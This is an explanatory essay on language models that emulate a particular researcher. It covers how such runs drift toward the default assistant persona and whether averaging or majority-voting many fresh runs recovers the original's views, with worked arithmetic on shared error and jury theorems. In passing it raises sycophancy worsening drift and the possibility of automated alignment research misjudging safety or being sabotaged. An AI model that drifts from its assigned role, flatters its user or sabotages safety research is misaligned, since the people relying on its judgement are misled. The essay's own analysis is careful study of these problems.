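# Combining independent runs of an emulated researcher to reduce persona drift

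## Emulated researchers, persona drift and the idea of combining fresh runs

An emulated researcher is a language model set up to answer questions and work on problems as a particular person, the original, would. The set-up can range from a prompt containing a biography to further training on everything the original has published. As emulations work, they tend to drift from the original and answer more and more like an ordinary AI assistant. One proposed remedy is to replace the single long session with many fresh copies that work on the same question, then combine their outputs into one answer. Nobody appears to have tried this with a named researcher and then checked the combined answer against that researcher on new problems. The arguments for and against it therefore rely on related work about drift, repeated sampling, voting and human judgement.

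### Why anyone would copy one person

Much of the work on automating AI research does not try to emulate a particular person. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods to reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy, and the methods were scored on public benchmarks. When a benchmark can score the results, it hardly matters whose way of thinking the agent has.

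Many questions in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend) have no benchmark. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, Carlsmith separates empirical alignment work, which looks to him like normal science, from conceptual work, where the remaining check is humans thinking about the answer, which he considers comparatively weak. This weakness matters most for the end product of alignment research, an overall judgement of whether a system is safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could get that judgement catastrophically wrong even if no agent tried to sabotage it. When nobody can score an answer, people rely on someone whose judgement they trust, and an emulated copy of that person would have more hours to give than the person does.

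There is also a safety argument for copying people, which Eliezer Yudkowsky made while criticising Paul Christiano's plan to build capable systems out of many human-like agents. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he granted that an exact imitation of a human would be as well aligned as the human, but he could not see how fast that guarantee weakens as the imitation gets worse. He thought an agent just like Christiano but five IQ points duller would keep most of it, while an agent that merely passes for human in conversation would keep none. Christiano replied that he did not find perfect imitation plausible and was not counting on it. Cohen and Hutter are more optimistic about imitation in general, and argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced imitators would likely not cause human extinction.

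The most ambitious version is the plan in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, which aims to emulate particular people fast enough to do alignment research at, say, a hundred times the usual speed. The plan is to train an imitator from scratch on neural and other biometric recordings of the person, and the paper warns emphatically against fine-tuning a huge general-purpose model instead. Prompting a language model with somebody's papers has the same motive, but very little of the plan's safety case applies to it.

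### What goes into an emulation

An emulated researcher requires a model, material from the original person (papers, posts, answers to questions), and some way to make the model use it. *MirrorMind* (2025) describes an elaborate system for simulating individual scientists. The software splits a scientist's papers into passages and indexes them so that the model can look up what the person wrote. It keeps dated summaries of how the person's thinking changed. It also maps the person's favoured concepts, with notes on typical reasoning and style, and puts that map in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any question. When a question arrives, the software finds the relevant period of the scientist's career, uses that period to guide its search for passages, and adds both to the prompt.

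The other route changes the model itself. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, gathered material on 217 AI researchers. They extracted the background, motivation, approach and solution from each paper's introduction. They put this history in the prompt in some trials and fine-tuned the model on it in others, training it further until its parameters absorbed the material. They held back each researcher's most recent topic and asked the model to reason about it, since repeating the person's old methods helps little on a new subject.

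Such material never captures the whole person. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that peer discussion, revision and the conventions of the field all shape a published introduction. Dead ends and private doubts mostly go unpublished. A model can also lose things that the material does contain. The method in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) compresses a long backstory into a short string of numbers, which tends to preserve a person's broad political orientation but lose finer details. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports that digital twins (models built to answer as specific people) convey the right content better with richer profiles, but still do not write like the individual. The *starting misfit* is the gap between emulation and original that exists before any work begins.

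*Fidelity* is how closely an output matches what the original would say, whether or not it is true. An *idiosyncrasy* is a stable view or habit of the original that similar people do not share. One measure that Gu and colleagues use, "taboo avoidance", illustrates idiosyncrasy well. If a researcher has spent years criticising fitting models to data by brute force, with no assumptions, a faithful emulation should not propose to collect a lot of data and train on it.

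### How a run comes loose from the person

A *run* is one execution of the emulated researcher from a clean start, with no access to other runs. Each time the model produces the next piece of text, it reads everything in the run so far, which is called its *context*. A run shows *persona drift* when it moves away from its assigned persona as the context grows.

The usual explanation for persona drift is that the persona instructions come at the beginning. As the run goes on, they make up a smaller share of what the model reads, and the newer text outweighs them. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) presents this decay of attention as a hypothesis with some support, and adds that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the other party in the conversation, may make drift worse.

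*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers first train a model to continue text of every kind, which leaves it able to produce many characters, and then train it to play a single one, a helpful, honest, harmless assistant. This is the *default persona*, the character a model shows when it has no other identity to adopt, and it is the obvious place for a drifting run to end up. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an earlier suggestion that models left without a human partner settle into whatever character their training reinforced most. Whether drifting runs all head the same way is an important question that has to be settled by measurement.

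(A warning about words. Lu and colleagues use "persona drift" for the model leaving the assistant character. Here the term means leaving the original, and the assistant is a likely destination.)

Drift can be hard to spot because the persona can remain in the text. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) distinguishes a persona that the conversation still represents from one that still speaks as "I". A run may describe the original researcher's opinions accurately and in detail, then give the assistant's verdict.

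Not every change is drift, because a real researcher who spends a week on a problem often ends it with a different opinion. The right comparison for a run that has done a week's worth of work is therefore the original researcher after the same week, but that is almost never available. The original also keeps reading and changing while the emulation stays as it was built, so *Alignment as uploading with more steps* predicts that even a full brain emulation will diverge from its source unless it keeps studying that source.

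### The procedure

If drift grows with context, an obvious countermeasure is to keep contexts short and restart often. Each restart has to clear the history rather than summarize it. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports that replacing the history with a summary does not reliably undo drift in long coding sessions, though it studied the assistant's own persona rather than an emulated researcher.

1. Fix the persona material: the model, the prompt or fine-tuned weights, and the documents the model can consult. Nothing in it changes from here on.
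2. Start *n* clean copies. None of them can see another's work.
3. Pose the same question to each, in the same words.
4. Collect the *n* outputs, and pull out of each whatever the next step needs, such as a yes or no, a probability, or the full written argument.
5. Apply an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns many outputs into one.
6. Return the single answer.

The copies start out identical, but their outputs differ because a language model normally picks each next word at random, favoring more probable words, and one early pick can change the rest of the argument. These differences among runs with identical inputs are called *run-to-run variation*, and combining runs would be pointless without them.

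Aggregation rules fall into three types. A vote returns the answer that the most runs reached, or an average or median can be used instead when the answers are numbers. A merge gives all the outputs to a model or a person, who writes a new answer from them. Selection scores the outputs and keeps the best one unchanged.

This procedure does two separate things. Starting each copy fresh reduces drift by limiting how long each copy works, and the aggregation rule deals with whatever differences remain at the end. Neither directly corrects the starting misfit, since every copy starts from the same material and lacks the same things.

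### An example

Suppose a laboratory has an oversight method in which a weaker, trusted model reads a stronger model's work and flags mistakes. To test the method, staff plant mistakes in the stronger model's work, and the weaker model has caught nearly all of them across several generations of models. The laboratory asks an emulated researcher how likely the method is to still work on models much stronger than today's.

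The original has never worked on oversight. Most experts with a similar background would look at the track record and say yes, at about 80%. The original would say no, and put the chance of success at about 30%. Years ago, on an unrelated subject, the original came to distrust planted mistakes as a test of anything, on the ground that people can only plant the mistakes they can already imagine. A much stronger model will make others. The doubt is unusual, it is there in the old papers for anyone who generalises from them, and it is the main reason to consult this person over the next one. (The laboratory, the people and the figures are all invented.)

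Suppose ten runs answer the question. Seven reason from the track record to "yes, 80%", and three make the connection to planted mistakes and answer "no, 30%". A vote returns yes. An average returns 65%, which no run gave and which matches neither the original nor the other experts. A merged memo might mention the doubt as a caveat to a favourable verdict, or might drop it. Selection keeps the doubt in full if the scorer happens to rank one of those three runs first, and otherwise omits it.

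If the counts are reversed, so that seven runs keep the doubt and three lose it, the same vote returns the original researcher's answer and discards the three runs that drifted.

### Two expectations

Those two sets of counts correspond to two views of what combining runs would do.

The hopeful view is that the emulation is roughly right and single runs go wrong by accident. The emulated researcher might get stuck on a side issue in one run, start to sound like the assistant in another, and misremember a paper in a third. These errors differ from run to run, so combining many runs should cancel them out and give an answer closer to the original researcher's than a typical run does. Christiano's proposal of reliability amplification, which takes votes among copies inside a longer computation, relies on a similar hope about rare failures.

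The pessimist argues that the runs all share the assistant's trained manner and a model that was trained on the whole field's literature and easily produces the field's usual opinion. The original researcher might raise an unusual doubt by connecting an old paper on another subject to a new question, but only some runs will make that connection. A vote would then discard the doubt as noise, even though it is the most personal part of the emulation. Averaging does not remove the *shared error*, which is the part of the difference from the original that recurs across runs, however large *n* gets.

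Everyone in this dispute can accept the arithmetic. A vote amplifies whichever answer is most common among the runs, and the disagreement is over which answer that is. It could easily differ from one question to the next. An emulation might hold firmly to views that the original researcher has stated in twenty papers but lose the ones that need working out, which are the views needed for a problem the original never worked on.

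### A true answer or the original's answer

Whether the vote for "yes" in the example counts as a failure depends on what the laboratory wanted. If the oversight method goes on to work, the combined answer was on the right side of the question and still misrepresented the original. If the method breaks, it missed on both counts. (One outcome is thin evidence about a probability in any case. It takes many such forecasts to tell a good 80% from a bad one.)

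A system can also become more accurate about a subject without becoming more faithful to the person it emulates. Yudkowsky argues, for example, that it is harder to build a program whose games a scholar could not tell from those of Shusaku, the nineteenth-century Go master, than to build one that beats him. A procedure that raises the share of correct answers therefore does not necessarily make them more like the original person's, and may make them less so where that person is wrong.

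Truth and fidelity need different checks. To check truth, one can wait for the outcome or use questions with known answers. To check fidelity, one has to ask the original researcher or compare the output with work by that researcher that the model never saw. "Accuracy" in this literature can mean either. *MirrorMind*, for instance, includes a factual test, in which the system must tell whether a scientist has worked on a given concept, and a stylistic test, in which it must pick the scientist's next paper from ten candidates. Both tests measure fidelity, so an emulation could score perfectly even if the scientist was wrong about everything.

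If all ten runs answer "yes, 80%", the laboratory learns that its emulation is consistent on this question, but not whether it matches the original researcher. The runs could agree because the emulation captured the researcher perfectly and the researcher holds that view, or because the model made no use of the researcher's papers from the start.

The reason to emulate a particular researcher is that the truth on some questions is out of reach for now, and that person's judgement is the nearest substitute. On those questions, a laboratory can check whether the emulation is faithful to the researcher before it has to act, but not whether its answers are true. Even checking fidelity takes some of the original researcher's time. A laboratory that only wants the truth might reasonably not care about fidelity, but then it is hard to see why it should emulate one researcher instead of asking the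 best model it has.

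## Whether runs drift at random or in the same direction

A run can differ from the original researcher for three reasons. The emulation may be inaccurate from the start (the starting misfit). The work may shift every run in the same direction, for instance towards the assistant's manner. Or a single run may drift in its own direction because the emulated researcher made an odd assumption early and built on it. Averaging runs reduces only this third kind of difference, so the procedure's value depends on how much of the drift is specific to individual runs and how much is shared.

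### What a clean restart removes

A restart throws away the context, and with it any drift that the context caused, shared or not. The starting misfit stays.

For a question that needs one short answer, a fresh copy therefore avoids nearly all drift. A restart helps less on a long task. In a forty-step task, the new copy is fresh only for the first few steps. By the fortieth, it has read as much text as the old copy had, of much the same kind, and if that kind of text made the old copy drift, it will probably make the new one drift too. Ten copies could start clean, never see each other's work and still drift in the same direction. Drift stays small if each copy stops early, regardless of how many copies there are.

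### Splitting drift into displacement and spread

Suppose some set of test questions turns a run's answers into a position, which could be one number (a probability) or many (scores on a dozen traits). Write $x_0$ for the average position of fresh copies and $X_t$ for the position of one run at turn $t$. Write $\mu_t$ for the average position at turn $t$ over all the runs that could have come from the same start on the same task. Then

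$$\mathbb{E}\lVert X_t - x_0\rVert^2 = \lVert \mu_t - x_0\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert X_t - \mu_t\rVert^2$$

The left side is the mean squared distance from the starting persona. The right side is the sum of the squared average displacement, which is the shared push, and the variance across runs. The equation follows from writing $X_t - x_0$ as $(\mu_t - x_0) + (X_t - \mu_t)$ and squaring, since the cross term averages to zero because deviations from a mean cancel. Averaging $n$ independent runs divides the variance by $n$ but does not change the average displacement. The next section works out this limit.

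This example returns to the oversight forecast, with new invented numbers. The original would say 30%, and fresh copies average 40%. After a long session the average has risen to 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points among runs. The mean squared distance from the starting persona's 40% is 25² + 15² = 850, which gives a typical distance of 29 points. Averaging 25 runs cuts the variance from 225 to 9 but reduces the typical distance by only four points, to 25.

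The shared error relative to the original is 35 points, because the starting misfit adds to the 25-point drift. Misfit and drift can also offset each other. If fresh copies had averaged 10%, the same drift would have moved them to 35%. That is closer to the original than where they started, but a study of drift would still have recorded a failure.

$\mu_t$ is defined over runs on the same task. If a study pools a hundred different conversations, its spread includes differences between topics, so it is a poor estimate of how much ten copies given the same question would vary.

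### Assigned personas slide towards the default

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* credits Kenneth Li and colleagues with the early finding, in 2024, that models drift significantly from their instructions within as few as eight rounds of conversation. Their set-up had two models talk to each other, and Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) object in *Persistent Personas?* that this mixes up the effect of a long conversation with the effect of having another model as the partner.

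Their own experiment had seven models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, for more than 100 rounds. Some conversations were interviews about the character, and others were ordinary requests for recipes or travel plans. The researchers cut off each conversation at ten different points and asked the same test questions at each one. As the conversations went on, the models' personality scores moved away from the character's reference values and towards the scores of the same model with no persona. The number of word patterns that distinguished a character's answers from the model's answers without a persona fell by 41% between the first round and the last. Larger models lost less of the character, but even the largest lost a significant amount.

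This is good evidence for a shared direction, and it comes from assigned personas, which is the relevant case. As the models lost the character, they returned to their default persona, and they did so faster in conversations about tasks, which are mostly what an emulated researcher would have. In the interview conversations, their answers to general instructions improved as the character faded, so a laboratory that tracked only the quality of the work might mistake the drift for progress. However, the experiment cannot show whether runs also scatter at random, because the models ran at temperature zero, which means they always chose the most probable next word. Apart from two shufflings of the questions, there was one run per condition.

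*Prompting Against Persona Drift*, from September 2026, comes closer to measuring both parts. Four models played students with moderate or severe ADHD symptoms who chatted with a friend about the school day for 28 turns. Every four turns, a panel of four judge models rated 18 symptoms, for a total between 0 and 54. In the 200 conversations without intervention, the mean total fell from 27.5 (standard deviation 7.7) to 7.6 (standard deviation 6.4).

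The average displacement is 19.9 points, or 396 when squared, and the final variance is 41. The mean squared distance is the sum of 396 and 41, so drift in a shared direction accounts for roughly nine-tenths of it. That share would be higher within a single model and severity, because the variance of 41 includes differences among models and between severities.

Several limitations weaken this finding somewhat. Totals cannot go below zero, so runs with totals near zero have little room to differ. Two runs with the same total may have lost different symptoms. The first rating covers the first four turns, so the "starting persona" may already have drifted. And a student who has described a bad morning may have fewer symptoms left to talk about, which would lower the score even if the persona had not drifted.

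The study's main purpose was to compare remedies. Repeating the whole persona slowed the later decline by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22–27%. An instruction that a monitoring model wrote to correct whichever symptoms had faded slowed it by 87%. Waiting for measured drift before stepping in had no overall advantage over a fixed schedule. The published means and standard deviations also allow the split for each remedy:

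| Remedy | Squared displacement | Variance | Total, one run | Total, average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 396 | 41 | 437 | 400 |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 256 | 49 | 305 | 261 |
| Whole persona, fixed schedule | 172 | 108 | 280 | 183 |
| Tailored instruction | 59 | 79 | 138 | 67 |

Without a remedy, averaging ten runs would remove less than a tenth of the total. With tailored instructions it would remove about half, because the instructions have already removed most of the part that averaging cannot. The last column is optimistic. Some of the extra variance probably comes from a remedy working better on some models than on others, and averaging ten runs of one model would not remove that. The monitor also used the same list of symptoms as the judges, so the tailored instructions may have prepared the models for that particular test.

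### Which topics move the default persona

To study the assistant character, Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles and recorded the average internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it produces text) for each role. They defined the Assistant Axis as the direction from the average role to the default assistant. A model's position along this axis shows how assistant-like the model is at that moment.

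Next they ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with another model playing the user. The models drifted only slightly from the assistant end when helping with coding and writing. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved them far from it, with all three models and all three simulated users. The content of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in a model's position, but only 10% of the change from the previous turn.

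If the latest message largely determines a model's position on the axis, identical copies that receive identical messages should drift in the same direction. This is an inference, because Lu and colleagues plot averages over varied conversations and do not branch many runs from one. Their models also had no assigned persona. For an emulated researcher, the coding result suggests that routine technical work will keep the model near the assistant end of the axis, away from the original researcher. Questions about what it is like to be an AI would push it towards the other end, which includes roles such as bard and ghost.

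The axis is also a poor measure for this purpose. Lu and colleagues place "researcher" among the roles close to the assistant end, and models asked to play such roles usually still call themselves AIs. A run's opinions could shift from the original researcher's to those of a typical researcher with little movement along the axis.

### Long sessions and the summaries they leave

*ContextEcho* studied much longer work. It used real coding sessions, one with 9,643 steps, and copied the state of each session at several points. Each copy answered a question, such as which programming language it liked best, and was then discarded so that the question could not affect the session. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). The drift gap is the score after meaningless filler of the same length minus the score after the real session.

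Across the 22 models the authors tested at 12 points in one session, the average gap ranged from −0.15, slightly more assistant-like than the control, to +0.83. A 23rd model, tested at a single point, reached +1.00. Seventeen of the 23 had a gap of at least 0.30. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of +1.20 and GPT-6 had one near zero, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the model.

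The gap was already there at the first checkpoint and then declined a little. A closer look at the opening steps showed that some models drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one barely at all. For work of this kind, restarting every thousand steps would help very little, because most of the drift happens long before the restart.

The authors also replaced the real history with a shuffled version and with the history of an unrelated session. Both shifted the models about as much as the real one did. The shift seems to come from working text in general, which is a strong hint that ten copies working on one long task would all be affected.

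It also helps to explain why summaries carry drift over, since a summary of a coding session is still working text. At the 169 points in 57 sessions where a summary replaced the history (coding tools call this *compaction*), the gap changed by an average of −0.03, within the 0.08 margin that the authors had decided in advance to treat as no difference. A new copy that starts from the old copy's notes therefore doesn't get a clean start, but without any notes it has to redo the work.

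Lu and colleagues found that coding keeps a model in its default persona, while *ContextEcho* found that it moves the model out. These findings seem to conflict, but the studies took quite different measurements. Lu and colleagues read activations while the model was answering coding questions, for 15 turns at most. *ContextEcho* changed the subject after a long session and scored the text of the reply, and it found that steering activations along one axis did not reproduce those scores. In its 23-model comparison, every model read a session that Claude had written, so some of the shift may be imitation of Claude's style. The absolute scores are also unreliable. Over all 57 sessions, the average gap was positive with some of the five families of judge models and negative with others, though the families agreed on which models drifted more.

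A run can drift toward the default assistant, but it may also take on the tone of whatever it has been reading. If all the copies read the same things, this would still push them in the same direction.

### Evidence for scatter

The best evidence that runs drift in different directions is about task accuracy. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions, for tasks such as coding and arithmetic, into pieces that a simulated user revealed one turn at a time. They tested 15 models and ran every instruction ten times.

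Average performance was 39% lower than when the model got the whole instruction at once. Laban and Hayashi split the loss into two parts. *Aptitude*, the 90th-percentile score among the ten runs, fell by 16%. *Unreliability*, the distance between the 90th and 10th percentiles, rose by 112%, to about 50 points out of 100, because the bad runs became much worse even though the good ones stayed fairly good. Lowering the temperature hardly helped. With both the model and the simulated user at zero, a gap of around 30 points remained, because one different word early on can lead to a different conversation.

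Their explanation suggests how runs could drift at random. Models gave a full answer before they had the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on that first answer. An emulated researcher could likewise settle on a framing at the third step and keep relying on it, and chance would partly determine which framing it chose.

But the split is weaker evidence for scatter than it looks, because four of the six tasks are scored as pass or fail. On such a task, a drop from nine successes in ten to six in ten widens the gap from almost nothing to the full scale, while the 90th percentile stays at 100. The scores also don't show what failed runs have in common, since ten runs get zero whether they make the same wrong assumption or different ones.

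When a fresh conversation contained all the pieces of the task in one prompt, models kept 95.1% of their original performance. Repeating the pieces at the end of the old conversation recovered only part of the loss. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when it got the pieces one by one, 76.6 when they were then repeated, and 90.9 when they were all in a fresh prompt. Laban and Hayashi advise users to collect their requirements and start again, though they did not test whether this rescues a conversation that has already gone wrong. Their fresh prompt held only what the user had said and none of the model's earlier attempts. That may be why it worked so much better than compaction did in *ContextEcho*, although Laban and Hayashi scored correct answers and *ContextEcho* scored manner.

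Later work has disputed the cause of the drop more than the drop itself. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute it to models misunderstanding what the user means, and report that a method aimed at this problem significantly reduces the loss. *SeDT* (2026), which proposes another remedy, keeps the division into aptitude and unreliability. If Liu and colleagues are right, an emulated researcher that receives its whole question at the start should be less affected. The 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

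Two studies of personas point to scatter more directly. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026; Guy Laban, not the Philippe Laban who ran the experiment above) generated ten conversations for each of 500 personas with each pairing of models. They converted the persona's side of each conversation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the distances between the lists. Conversations by the same persona were 0.08 to 0.34 apart on average, compared with about 0.5 for different personas. The spread depended heavily on the partner model. It was at most 0.09 with GPT-4o-mini and at least 0.18 with DeepSeek-V3.2. Their drift score measures how far an answer during the conversation is from the answer given before it began, but not the direction of the change, so ten runs could get the same score whether or not they drifted the same way.

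*Point of Order* (2025) simulated civic meetings and compared early turns with late ones. Prompted personas drifted more, and less predictably, than fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning reduced the average change in speaker-attribution accuracy from 0.128 to 0.080. Some of the scatter between runs may therefore come from how a laboratory builds its emulation.

### How the evidence divides

Drift in manner and personality seems to be mostly in a shared direction. Fictional characters return to the default, simulated students lose their symptoms together, and almost any coding history moves a given model in much the same way. The content of particular answers varies a lot between runs, at least in whether the answers are right. An emulated researcher's conclusions depend on both. If one run misreads a paper by accident, the other runs can correct it. But if it comes to weigh evidence as an assistant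 would, the other runs have probably done the same.

None of these studies measured a real researcher's judgement on a research problem. A habit of distrusting planted mistakes differs from both personality traits and arithmetic answers, and could behave like either.

### The missing measurement

A simple experiment would settle this. Experimenters would start 50 runs of one emulated researcher on the same long problem. At the start and after, say, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 turns, they would copy each run and ask the copy 20 test questions, as *ContextEcho* does, so that the questions don't affect the run. The questions should have answers that can shift in either direction, such as probabilities, and should include points on which the real researcher is known to differ from colleagues. The experimenters would then report the mean and variance of the answers across runs at each checkpoint.

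*ContextEcho* already uses branches, but they stop after answering a question, and the branches needed here would have to keep working. *SPASM* has many runs per persona, but it reports their spread over whole conversations and does not report the direction in which they drift.

Each copy should be asked each question more than once, because its answers can vary and that noise would otherwise be mistaken for differences between runs. The squared displacement of a 50-run average overestimates the squared shared drift by one-fiftieth of the variance between runs, so the analysis should subtract that amount. The model should also do the same work without the persona, to show whether the runs are drifting toward its behavior in that condition. The original researcher should answer the questions before seeing the problem and again after working on it, so that a sensible change of mind isn't counted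 as drift.

With three repeats, the emulation would give 18,000 short answers. *ContextEcho* scored 51,089 in its analysis of 57 sessions. The main constraint would be the original researcher's time.

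## How much error averaging and voting can remove

Averaging leaves the shared error unchanged, and voting can increase it, because a wrong answer that is frequent across runs can become nearly certain to win the vote.

### Averages

Let $\theta$ be the probability that the original would give, and suppose that run $i$ answers

$$A_i = \theta + b + \varepsilon_i$$

where $b$ is the shared error and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise specific to that run. The noise has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $s$, and it is independent from run to run. The average of $n$ runs is $\theta + b$ plus the average noise, which has a variance of $s^2/n$. The mean squared error is therefore

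$$\mathbb{E}(\bar{A}_n - \theta)^2 = b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

This resembles the earlier split of drift into displacement and variance, but it measures distance from the original, so $b$ includes both the starting misfit and any drift the runs share.

In the oversight forecast, the original would say 0.30 and fresh copies average 0.40, so $b$ is 0.10. Suppose that $s$ is also 0.10.

| Runs | $b^2$ | $s^2/n$ | Root-mean-square error |
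|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.141 |
| 4 | 0.0100 | 0.0025 | 0.112 |
| 10 | 0.0100 | 0.0010 | 0.105 |
| 25 | 0.0100 | 0.0004 | 0.102 |
| Unlimited | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.100 |

Averaging four runs removes three quarters of the squared error that averaging can remove. Once $n$ exceeds $s^2/b^2$, the shared error makes up most of the remaining squared error, and better persona material would help more than extra runs. That happens at the second run here, but would happen at the tenth if $s$ were 0.30.

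A laboratory can estimate $s$ from the runs, but not $b$. With 25 runs, it would calculate a standard error of 0.02 and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.36 to 0.44. That interval is for the emulation's average, and the original's 0.30 is well outside it. More runs would narrow the interval but leave it centered near 0.40.

The shared error can also differ from question to question. Suppose an emulation is 0.10 too high on half of all questions and 0.10 too low on the other half. Its errors average to zero overall, so it might look unbiased, but the floor on every question is still 0.10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls the assumption of unbiased estimates essential to the theorem about averages, but also suspicious.

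Averaging does at least have a guarantee. Its mean squared error is never higher than that of a single run of the same quality, whatever $b$ is. (Some single runs will still be closer. With bell-shaped noise and the figures above, about 48% of them land nearer to 0.30 than the unlimited average does, though nobody can tell which ones without knowing the original's answer.)

### Votes between two answers

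Voting has no such guarantee. The basic result is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. Suppose each voter independently picks the correct one of two answers with the same probability $p > 1/2$. Then the probability that the majority is correct rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

For an emulated researcher, "correct" can mean "what the original would say", because the proof of a jury theorem never uses the reason an answer is correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem requires only that there is a correct answer that does not depend on the voting process. Views the original already holds meet that condition, but views they would form only after reading the combined answer do not.

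With $n$ runs, the majority matches the original with probability

$$M_n(p) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

As $n$ grows, the share of runs that match the original settles near $p$. With enough runs, the matching runs will therefore reliably be a majority if $p$ is even slightly above one half, and a minority if it is slightly below. In the second case, the theorem implies that adding runs makes a majority vote less likely to match the original.

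List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculate that a majority of 11 voters who are each right with probability 0.60 is right with probability 0.753. This rises to 0.926 with 51 voters and 0.979 with 101. If each run of the emulated researcher matches the original with probability 0.40, these figures are subtracted from 1, so the majority matches with probability 0.247 for 11 runs and 0.021 for 101. When each voter is right with probability 0.51, even a majority of 1,001 is right with probability only 0.737. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives a bound under which halving the distance between each voter's probability and one half roughly quadruples the number of votes needed.

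In the oversight example, three runs in ten made the connection to planted mistakes. If that is the true rate, a majority vote of 11 runs returns the original's "no" only 8% of the time. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same failure in votes on what is true, where agents with shared biases outvote a minority that reasoned correctly.

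A larger majority is more likely to be correct only if $p$ is above one half. For a known $p$, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority with a lead of $d$ votes is correct as $1/(1+((1-p)/p)^d)$. With 14 voters at 0.70, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 split. The probability depends only on $p$ and the lead, so an 8–6 majority is as likely to be correct as a 2–0 majority. If $p$ is 0.40, however, a larger lead makes the majority less likely to match the original, and a unanimous vote of 11 would match only about 1% of the time. The votes alone cannot show whether $p$ is 0.40 or 0.60, because both values produce a lead of any given size with the same frequency.

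With many runs, averaging therefore gives a smaller error than voting when most runs have lost the original's view, and a larger one when most have kept it. In the oversight example, where seven runs in ten answer 0.80 and three answer 0.30, a single run has a root-mean-square error of 0.42. The average of many such runs misses the original's answer of 0.30 by 0.35, and the vote misses it by 0.50. If these proportions are reversed, the average misses by 0.15 and the vote approaches the original's answer.

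The laboratory could also set a different threshold. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents (2026)* uses votes from 28 language models to choose thresholds when wrongly accepting something and wrongly rejecting it are not equally harmful. A laboratory that prefers false alarms to missed doubts could report any doubt that at least 3 of 11 runs raise. If 30% of runs raise the original's doubt, this rule reports it 69% of the time. It would also report about 9% of the stray objections that each appear in 10% of runs, and a long answer can contain many such objections.

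### More than two answers

List and Goodin extend Condorcet's theorem to plurality votes, which allow more than two options. They show that the right answer only has to be more probable than each other option, even if its probability is below one half.

How errors are distributed therefore matters a great deal. In one of their calculations, the right answer has a probability of 0.35, and the four other options have 0.20, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15. The right answer wins outright 51% of the time with 11 voters and 97% with 101. In another, with options at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the option at 0.40 wins outright 69% of the time with 101 voters and 96.5% with 1,001.

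Now suppose each run gives the original's answer with probability 0.35 and the field's usual answer with probability 0.40. The original's answer is as likely in each run as it was in the five-option case, but with enough runs it almost always loses the vote. Plurality voting works well when errors scatter, as with ten different misreadings of a paper, but badly when they concentrate on one answer, as they would if the runs shared a drift towards the assistant's opinions.

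Voting also requires deciding which answers count as the same. Suppose 36% of runs say "yes" and 64% say "no" in three versions, given by 24%, 20% and 20% of runs. A vote that counts the versions separately would return "yes".

### The effective number of votes

When runs tend to be right or wrong together, ten votes contain less information than ten independent ones. To measure this, score each run 1 if it matches the original and 0 if it does not, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the scores of two runs. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems (2026)* derives the adjustment from the variance of the vote. The variance of the share of matching runs is

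$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

Independent votes would have a variance of $p(1-p)$ divided by their number, so this variance is the same as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. As Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, calculates, eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 amount to 2.6 votes. However many attempts there are, the effective number cannot exceed $1/\rho$, which is 3.3 in this case.

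In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, and Kohli counted an error whenever a model disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. The mean correlation between errors was 0.391, so the nine models had $9/(1+8\times0.391) = 2.18$ effective votes. Adding more models with the same mean correlation could raise this to at most about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent voters of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

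Kohli's nine models were scored on agreement with a crowd's labels, not with one person's views. They also came from different developers, while copies of an emulated researcher share the same weights and persona material. The copies' errors are therefore probably more correlated, though nobody has measured this.

### Independent on each question, correlated across questions

Fresh copies cannot see each other's work, but $\rho$ may still not be zero. According to the Stanford entry, it is a mistake to assume that votes are uncorrelated just because they do not influence each other, since they can still be correlated through common causes such as shared evidence. For copies of one emulation, the common causes include the model, the persona material and the question itself.

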